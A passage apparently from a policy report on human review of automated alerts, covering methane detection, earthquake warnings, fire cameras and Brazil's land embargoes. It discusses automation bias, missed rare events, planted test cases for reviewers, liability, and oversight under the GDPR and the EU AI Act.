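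When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the wrong answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and a confusing question might produce both a wrong answer and a convincing source, so the sources may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result is a warning for any operator that plans to show analysts the software's reasons.

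The figure that matters for monitoring is *r*, which the opening section assumed to be 0.90 for a methane notice. The next table replaces that value with the mammography results and keeps the other numbers (12% of flags real, *B* = 100, *F* = 20, *d* = 0.05, *c* = 1).

| Reviewer | *r* | Precision after review | Average gain per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12% | −5.6 |
| Inexperienced | 0.20 | 14% | −3.7 |
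| Very experienced | 0.46 | 19% | 0.8 |
| Opening assumption | 0.90 | 56% | 8.6 |

UNEP would do better to send no notices than to rely on the inexperienced reviewer. The break-even point is an *r* of about 0.41. An operator that has never measured its reviewers' performance can't know which row applies to it.

People who oversee AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, can work hard and still make mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A log showing that a reviewer opened every image and spent four minutes on each would therefore be weak evidence that the review was effective.

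### When real events are rare

Reviewers who defer to the machine accept too much of its output, but when real events are rare, reviewers tend to miss them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%.

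Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People's ability to tell targets from other objects barely changed, but the amount of evidence they wanted before saying "present" shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. The analysis found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the biggest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had usable data. Lapses of attention also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most missed rare targets to drifting attention.

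This matches what happened at NASA, where the manual process left out perhaps a quarter or more of the large methane plumes. It also means that an operator can change which mistakes its reviewers make by changing the software. MARS analysts see a queue where roughly one flag in ten is real, so they may reject too many real plumes. The analysts who check NASA's Reviewer 0 see alerts that are 93% correct, so the greater danger is that they start approving everything. Nobody seems to have tested this on methane analysts, but it follows from the two lines of research together.

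### What trained analysts add

However, the analysts in the test-ban network do improve on the automatic list, both by discarding events and by adding them. They have days to work, records from many stations, and permission to search for events the software missed.

The medical research also suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias on familiar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI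 gave false findings, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear fell from 63% to 23%, while the most experienced readers' share stayed at 63%.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar effect of training in a simulation of breast-imaging decisions. Residents chose the right management in 84.0% of cases when the AI estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong, and the drop was concentrated among those early in their training. Experience helps, but the mammography experiment shows that it doesn't protect people completely.

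People may be more critical of a machine's judgment than of a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. But overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because its threshold let through more false positives than the second readers could make up for.

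Chanda and colleagues also found that overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the sensible conclusion is narrower than Green's. People can improve on software when they know the subject and can check its output against independent evidence, but a reviewer who has the same information as the software and a long queue may add almost nothing.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

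People who receive a warning also review it, in a sense, because they decide whether to believe it. Many students at Seton Hall University in New Jersey had learned to ignore its frequent false fire alarms before a fire in January 2000 killed three students. This single case doesn't show how often false alarms lead people to ignore real ones.

Research is mixed on whether false alarms weaken people's response to later weather warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher share of false warnings, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after evacuation orders for two hurricanes in 1996 and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence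 on whether people left the second time. The results may differ because people can follow a hurricane for days and see why it turned away, while false tornado warnings are rarely explained. Google's earthquake survey also suggests that people tolerate false alarms, though annoyed people may not have answered it.

An operator can account for lost trust by adding the harm it causes to *F*. If a warning has *B* = 100 and *F* = 20, the threshold is 17%. If each false alarm makes 10% of people ignore the next real warning, the extra harm is 10 and the threshold rises to 23%. If those people ignore the next ten real warnings, the extra harm is 100 and the threshold rises to 55%. Surveys should therefore measure how long people ignore warnings after a false alarm, which matters far more than whether they complain about it.

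### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer should have at least one piece of evidence that the software did not use and that could show the alert to be false. For a methane plume, this might be an image from another day. For a fire, it is a second camera, and for an embargo, the clearing permit. This recommendation rests mainly on the opening section's arithmetic about shared errors. *Looks Fine to Me* also gives some support, since it found that activity achieved little without the decisive test.

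Having reviewers record an opinion before they see the software's is useful because the record shows how often the software changes their minds and in which direction. It does not reliably keep them from abandoning correct answers. Many of the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues did so even though they had recorded their opinions first.

When there is no time for human review before a system acts, people have to make their decisions earlier. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people should set limits and escalation conditions beforehand, then inspect the logs afterwards and revise the limits. Their argument is philosophical rather than experimental and concerns AI agents, but a well-run earthquake warning system works in much the same way.

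### How much work a reviewer can take

Workload limits rest on arithmetic. Suppose alerts arrive at random, one person reviews them, and each takes five minutes on average, with the usual variation in a queue of this kind. If the reviewer is busy a share *u* of the time, the average wait before a review begins is

5 × *u*/(1 − *u*) minutes.

Alerts wait 5 minutes for a reviewer who is busy half the time, 20 minutes for one who is busy 80% of the time, and 95 minutes for one who is busy 95% of the time. To keep waits short, a fire service therefore has to pay for staff who often have nothing to do, which is hard to defend when budgets are set. Lightning starts many fires at once, so the real waits would be longer.

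With slow hazards, a backlog of unreviewed flags is tolerable if the operator can estimate how many real events it contains. UNEP's analysts had left 112,778 flags unreviewed after eleven months. If they checked 500 at random and found ten real plumes, they could estimate that the backlog held between about 1,100 and 4,100. A random sample of scenes with no flags would reveal events that the software had missed.

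### Testing reviewers with planted cases

Airport screeners already work with planted cases. Software projects a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, tells the screener immediately if they catch it, and records their score. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls too low goes back for training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets.

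In one experiment, students searched 250 displays for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 planted cases raised the share of real targets they found, with almost no extra false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the share rose from 68% to 76%. But when students searched for two different letters and the planted cases contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Planted cases for methane analysts would therefore have to include small plumes, coal mines in mountains and leaks in apparent wilderness, as well as typical gas plants.

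There is evidence that planted test cases can help, but it comes only from experiments with students and letters. Recommendations for using them in monitoring rest mostly on argument. An operator should plant both convincing false alarms and real events, because automation bias leads analysts to confirm false alarms, while rarity leads them to reject real events. MARS analysts confirmed or rejected about 95 flags a day, so five planted cases a day would add about 5% to their work. After 20 days, the team would have judged 100 planted cases. If all 100 were false alarms and analysts rejected 60, the estimate of *r*, the share of false alarms they reject, would be 0.60, give or take 10 points. Splitting the cases evenly between false alarms and real events would double the time needed to estimate *r* with the same precision.

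Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, telling people the result after every case made them more reluctant to say "present", presumably because they kept hearing that nothing was there. Giving reviewers feedback only on planted test cases avoids this. The software also has to remove each planted case before anyone sends a letter or a fire engine.

### When to reopen a threshold

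No experiment has tested when a threshold should change, so the advice here rests on argument alone. The inputs to *F*/(*F* + *B*) are a good guide to when. A new satellite can suddenly lower *p*, as EnMAP's images did for UNEP's networks. A new law can change *F*, for instance if it leads banks to refuse listed farms all loans, not just subsidised ones.

Operators should also set in advance the number of errors that will trigger a review. Suppose an operator promises a precision of at least 90%. If its precision is exactly 90%, ten or more of the next 50 alerts will be wrong only about 2.5% of the time. Ten errors in 50 is therefore a reasonable trigger, and outsiders can easily check it. There should also be a limit on missed events, because otherwise the operator will have an incentive to avoid reviews by sending fewer alerts.

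A single embarrassing error is usually a bad reason to change a threshold. The false Nevada earthquake warning came from faulty data. Requiring stronger predicted shaking before sending a warning would have delayed or prevented real warnings without fixing the communications link. The notice for asteroid 2024 YR4 ended in an all-clear, as nearly all notices issued at a 1% impact probability will, and IAWN would gain nothing by waiting for 5% before issuing the next one.

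## Who answers for an error, and how a decision can be checked

ShakeAlert warned people about a Nevada earthquake that had not happened after seismic stations supplied false readings and software accepted them. USGS issued the alert, and phone apps passed it on. Several organisations were involved, and each could have blamed another. Investigators have to find the step that went wrong before they can work out who should answer for an automated error.

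### Where a wrong result can start

The table lists the five parties that can cause a wrong result. The first three examples come from real cases, and the last two are hypothetical.

| Party | Example of an error | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Nevada stations send false readings | Signals from neighbouring stations |
| Model builder | Google's software stops updating its magnitude estimate after ten seconds | A replay of the earthquake through the same version of the software |
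| Operator | UNEP leaves flags unreviewed, some of which may be real plumes | A random sample of the backlog |
| Body that sets the threshold | Brazil's monetary council sets a limit so low that flood damage puts a farm on the list | A count of listed farms that broke no law |
| Body that acts | A bank rejects a valid clearing permit | The loan file |

Google fills the first four roles in its earthquake system, apart from the phones themselves, so it is clear who should explain a failure, but nobody else has the data to contradict Google's account. Brazil's credit rule, by contrast, divides the work among INPE, the property register, the environment ministry, the monetary council and the banks. A farmer may have to try several of them before finding the one that can correct a mistake. A single office that had to accept every complaint and pass it to the right body would spare farmers that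 search.

EU law divides responsibility in a similar way. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a company builds an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model, the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) have separate duties. One company can hold more than one of these roles.

Errors caused by missing data are the hardest to blame on anyone, because often nobody had promised to supply the data. Global Fishing Watch, a platform that tracks fishing boats by satellite, fills gaps in its map with governments' own vessel data. *Scrutinizing environmental governance in a digital age* (Kloppenburg, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reported that only Indonesia and some Latin American countries had shared theirs. Boats under other flags were harder to see, so a country that shared its data could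 look worse than one that kept its data secret.

### Who has to explain, and to whom

| System | After a false action | After a missed one |
|---|---|---|
| UN methane alerts | UNEP, to member states and donors, who can cut its support | UNEP for an unsent notice, and the company for an unrepaired leak if national law requires a repair |
| US super-emitter rule, if it takes effect | The notifier, to EPA, which can end its certification | The company, to EPA, for ignoring a notice, but nobody for a leak that no notifier reported |
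| Brazil's land embargoes | Ibama, to the owner and the courts, which can lift the embargo | Ibama, to the Supreme Court, for its overall results |
| Brazil's farm credit rule | The bank, to the borrower, who can take it to court | The bank, to the Central Bank, which can penalise it |
| Earthquake warnings | USGS, to Congress, which controls its budget, and Google, mainly to its users and the press | The same bodies, if anyone discovers the failure |
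| Jamaica's catastrophe bond | The firm that calculates the result, to the parties, who can have it corrected within the deadline | The same |
| Test-ban monitoring | The accusing state, to other states, at a diplomatic cost | CTBTO, to its member states |
| California's fire cameras | CAL FIRE, to the state government, which controls its budget | The same |

The two columns differ because a false action usually harms someone who knows about it. The owner of an embargoed farm can name the agency, the date and the loss. An unrepaired methane leak harms everyone slightly, so nobody has as clear a reason to complain.

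If false alarms draw more complaints than missed events, an operator that learns about its mistakes only from complaints will become too cautious about acting. Suppose that acting on a real event has a benefit *B* of 100 and acting on a false alarm does a harm *F* of 20, so the operator should act when the probability of a real event is above 17%. Suppose also that half of all false alarms lead to a complaint, but only one in a hundred missed events does. An operator that weighted each error by the complaints it received would treat *F* as 10 and *B* as 1, which would raise its threshold to 91%. To avoid this, the operator has to look for missed events itself.

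### Immunity and disclaimers

Some operators can explain a mistake but are almost impossible to sue for it. UNEP is part of the United Nations, which the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects from "every form of legal process" unless it waives its immunity. The convention also requires the UN to provide a way to settle private disputes. In 2016 a US appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in a suit by Haitians who blamed UN peacekeepers for a cholera epidemic, even though they argued that the UN had given them no way to settle their claims. If UNEP wrongly named a company as the source of a plume, the company could ask for a correction but probably couldn't win damages in court.

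The US Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the government but excludes claims about discretionary functions, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". This exclusion covers choices that involve weighing policy aims, such as cost against safety. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that it does not apply when an employee ignored a specific instruction in a law, regulation or policy.

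A federal appeals court applied the exclusion to weather monitoring in *Brown v. United States* (1986). Fishermen had drowned in a 1980 storm that the National Weather Service failed to forecast after a wind sensor on a government buoy malfunctioned. The trial court awarded damages because the government had not repaired the sensor. The appeals court reversed the award because it considered how the government ran its forecasting service a matter of policy.

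USGS could probably use the same defence for its choice of how many stations must agree before ShakeAlert sends a warning. Its defence would be weaker if a binding procedure required staff to disconnect a faulty station and they had not done so. Precise rules make an agency's work easier to check but also give claimants more grounds to sue, so agencies have a reason to keep their procedures vague. The exclusion applies only to claims for money, so a company can still ask a court to overturn an agency's final decision, such as a finding that it broke a regulation.

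Private operators rely on their terms of service to limit their liability. Google's general 2024 US terms provide its services "as is" and, as far as the law allows, limit its total liability to $200 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. The terms do not limit liability for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and local law can override such limits. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, for instance, a term that excludes a seller's liability for a consumer's death or injury may be unfair. Even without the limit, someone injured in Türkiye would have to show that Google owed them a warning and that a few more seconds would have prevented the injury.

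There is a good case for limiting damages, because a company that faced claims from everyone it failed to warn might close the whole service. Google disabled its alerts in Brazil after a false alarm. But that risk does not justify taking 29 months to publish a full account of a failure.

### The L'Aquila trial

Prosecutors in Italy tried to hold individuals responsible for a missed warning. In early 2009, a series of small earthquakes worried people in L'Aquila, and scientists and officials met there on 31 March to discuss the risk. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. That claim had no sound basis in seismology. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck on 6 April and killed more than 300 people.

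In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge found that they had assessed the risk poorly and reassured residents, some of whom stayed indoors when they would otherwise have slept outside. He did not blame them for failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody could have done. In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two years. Italy's highest criminal court upheld that result in 2015.

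The appeals court separated the scientific assessment from what an official, De Bernardinis, told the public. The scientists had given an uncertain assessment to other experts, while De Bernardinis had made a specific claim to people who were deciding whether to leave their homes. The distinction is sensible, and it corresponds to the division between the operator of a monitoring system and the body that acts on its output.

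The first verdict also shows the danger of punishing people for advice about risk. An adviser who may go to prison for a missed earthquake, but suffers nothing for a false alarm, has a strong reason to warn too often. If fear of punishment makes a missed event count ten times as much, *B* in the earlier example rises from 100 to 1,000, and the adviser warns once the probability reaches 2% instead of 17%. The adviser could also refuse to give advice, leaving the public with less information. One trial cannot show how common either reaction is.

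Automated warnings make individual punishment even harder to justify. No engineer at Google decided that a particular family in Türkiye should get a quiet alert. The ten-second limit was a design choice, and testing and management should have caught its effects. Air accident investigations are a better model. Under the international rules for civil aviation, their sole purpose is to prevent accidents, so people have less reason to hide what went wrong. Courts can still deal separately with lies and recklessness.

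### When an automated finding counts as a decision

People need a way to challenge automated findings about them, whether or not anyone deserves punishment. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards.

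An operator could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by saying that it only supplies information and someone else decides. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a credit information agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

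The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It held that a score with such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise there would be a gap in the customer's legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer, points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the agency that produces the score as well as the lender.

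Where national law authorises an automated decision about a person, that person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. The organisation must also use suitable statistical methods and reduce the risk of errors.

Brazil's credit rule creates a similar gap, since the bank refuses the loan based on a list it can't correct. A farmer under a similar rule in the EU could argue that the list was the real decision, but would face several obstacles. Article 22 protects individuals, so a company that owns a farm could not use it. People outline the clearings on the PRODES maps, so the process may not be solely automated. Finally, the SCHUFA case concerned a prediction about a person's behaviour, whereas the Brazilian list records what happened to a piece of land.

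According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), how heavily a decision-maker relies on a score is a question of fact. For monitoring systems, a court might look at how often reviewers approve the software's findings, but that figure can mislead. If 12% of findings are correct and reviewers keep all of those, a reviewer who removes 90% of the false findings approves 21% of the total, while one who removes only 20% approves 82%. If 93% are correct, the same two reviewers approve 94% and 99%. With good software, a high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone is checking, and planted test cases are much better evidence.

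Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, also lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, including decisions about their credit profiles. But it does not require a person to carry out the review. Brazil's government removed that requirement from the original 2018 text, and in 2019 the president vetoed an attempt by Congress to restore it. A bank could therefore rerun the same check and call it a review, which would repeat any error caused by a wrong boundary in the register.

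Under the LGPD, a company must explain its criteria on request, but it may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination. This audit is narrower than the accuracy audit that a farmer with a valid permit would need.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider might comply even if its customers' overseers correct very few.

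Most of the monitoring described in the earlier sections would not be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, even if it took place in the EU. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce an output, which excludes simple fixed rules such as the pressure test in Jamaica's bond. Its list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and does not include environmental monitoring as a category, so a methane-alert system would not be high-risk merely because it used a neural network.

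The clearest exception is the dispatch of emergency services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples on both sides:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread, and dispatches crews or clearly recommends where to send staff | Yes, even if staff make the final decision |
| Interprets fire or flood risk so that commanders can position crews in advance | No, if it only prepares an assessment that people evaluate and confirm |
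| Identifies flood-prone areas, models fire spread or monitors seismic activity, with no link to dispatch | No |

The European Commission states that adding a person to the process does not change a system's purpose and so cannot by itself remove the system from the high-risk class. In the second example, however, the exemption does depend on analysts and a commander evaluating the software's work. When fires are already burning, it may be hard to tell whether the software is preparing a decision or recommending one.

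Smoke-detection software would probably be on the high-risk list if it were connected to an automatic dispatch system, but could fall outside it if it only reported smoke. The Commission would assess the connected detection and dispatch software as a single system, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting it into separate products. If a fire agency converted a purchased smoke detector into a dispatch tool, the agency could take on the provider's duties under Article 25. If Dryad sells its firefighting drones in the EU, software that sends them to fires may well count as high-risk.

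A few other monitoring systems could be covered as safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission gives the example of a system that links live water levels to lock controls to protect road traffic during floods. In contrast, robots that patrol a heating plant and can only detect problems have no safety function. By this reasoning, an AI system that closed gas valves after detecting an earthquake would probably be high-risk, but one that only sent an alert to the control room might not be.

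The law enforcement category would probably not include a land embargo like Ibama's, because the guidelines distinguish criminal investigation from administrative work, even for customs authorities that do both. The credit category covers the creditworthiness of individuals but not of companies. So some of the systems that can harm a farmer most would fall outside the Act, even if they used AI.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency dispatch, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule covers systems meant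 for public authorities, which under the original Act had to comply by 2 August 2030.

The guidelines could also change. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) predicts that the final version will appear by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

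### What each kind of check can find

| Means of checking | Error it can find | Error it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Archived inputs and versioned models | A result that the stated data and software do not produce | A false reading that the archive preserved faithfully |
| Logs | A skipped step, a late review or an unexplained override | A careless review that followed every step |
| Rerun by a second team | A coding slip or a doubtful judgement | A mistake in data or assumptions that both teams share |
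| Blind test with known events | Missed events and false alarms under the test's conditions | Failures in places or conditions that the test left out |
| Published error records | A satellite, region or type of site with unusually many errors | Errors that nobody has discovered |
| Outside audit | Errors that the operator overlooked or had a reason to hide | Rare errors that fall outside the sample |
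| Appeal with a deadline | A wrong finding about a particular person or site | Missed events, and errors that nobody appeals |

Archives are the most basic of these checks because several of the others depend on them. Operators have to keep the software as well as the data. The earlier version of NET-VISA, the test-ban network's event-finding program, kept relearning from recent data, so a second team would need the probabilities from one particular week to reproduce its result for the tremor of June 2020. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

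Rerunning a model on its original inputs can check the calculation, but not whether the inputs were right. If a second team had rerun the drought model for Malawi, it would have got the same figure of 20,594 people, because the inputs included the wrong type of maize. Official US methane estimates have a similar weakness because they add up companies' own engineering calculations. According to the Kleinman Center's *Remote Sensing-Based Monitoring Networks*, one study based on measurements found that oil and gas fields emitted roughly three times the government's estimate. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic in the companies' reports would have missed this difference.

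The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which can be too short. An investigation that began a year after Google's failure in Türkiye would have needed older records. Brazil's credit list includes clearings from as far back as 2019, so the evidence behind a listing should be kept for as long as the listing can affect a loan.

A blind test can measure missed events directly, as the controlled methane releases in Arizona did, but teams that know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual. Hiding test cases in the ordinary queue reduces this problem.

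Appeals and random audits work best together. In the earlier illustration, about 145 of Ibama's 3,830 collective embargoes were wrong. If a fifth of those owners appealed successfully, the appeals would correct 29 mistakes. An agency that published only its successful appeals would report an error rate of 0.8% instead of the true 3.8%. Auditors who visited 300 randomly chosen plots would expect to find only about 11 mistakes, but could estimate the total from that sample. Sampling is much weaker for rare errors. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one mistake.

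An auditor also needs independence from the operator and access to its records. An auditor that the operator can dismiss may soften its findings, and one that sees only cases the operator selected will miss the errors the operator wanted to hide. The auditor should draw the sample itself and include cases in which the system did nothing. EPA's certified observers can question a company's claim that it has no large leaks, but they can't audit EPA's decision not to forward a notice because they don't see the agency's internal records.

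A deadline for appeals has to bind the body that decides them, and someone has to choose what happens if that body misses it. A farmer could automatically receive a sowing loan after 30 days if the documents are complete. Lifting an embargo automatically would be riskier if land is still being cleared, because the damage could not be undone. In that case, the appeal could go to a different official with the power to decide it.

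### How much to publish

Outsiders can check a decision only if they have the relevant data. Kloppenburg and colleagues cite a study from Peru in which environmental activists used satellite images from Global Forest Watch to persuade policymakers to act against a company. But public data do not guarantee equal scrutiny, because the platform's users look mostly at South East Asia and South America and pay less attention to the forests of Canada, Russia and the United States.

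Some data should stay private. The Kleinman Center warns that remote sensing raises concerns about privacy, civil liberties and national security. Phones that detect earthquakes reveal where their owners are, and hilltop cameras can record people unconnected to a fire. Google could publish the number of alerts per district and leave out districts with very few phones. An auditor bound by confidentiality could check more detailed records without making anyone's movements public.

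Security can justify keeping secret the exact tests that ShakeAlert uses to reject false readings, since someone might try to fool them, but it is a poor reason not to say which kind of safeguard failed. USGS could have said whether the software accepted readings it should have rejected or whether a test was missing, without giving the exact limits.

Publishing a threshold can also help people evade it. Someone who cleared 12 hectares in the Amazon could try to register the land as two properties with 6 hectares of clearing each, which would keep both below the credit rule's limit. The limit should still be public, because honest farmers need to know the rule that decides whether they can borrow. To detect evasion, the ministry could compare old and new boundaries in the register and check a random sample of farms just below the limit.

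Secrecy offers even less protection with satellites, because anyone can calculate when most of them will pass overhead. A company could delay a planned release of gas until the satellite has gone. To counter this, the operator can use several satellites and keep its requests for extra images secret until the images are taken. It can then publish the images after a short delay; UNEP waits 30 days. By then the company can no longer avoid the observation, but outsiders can still check it.
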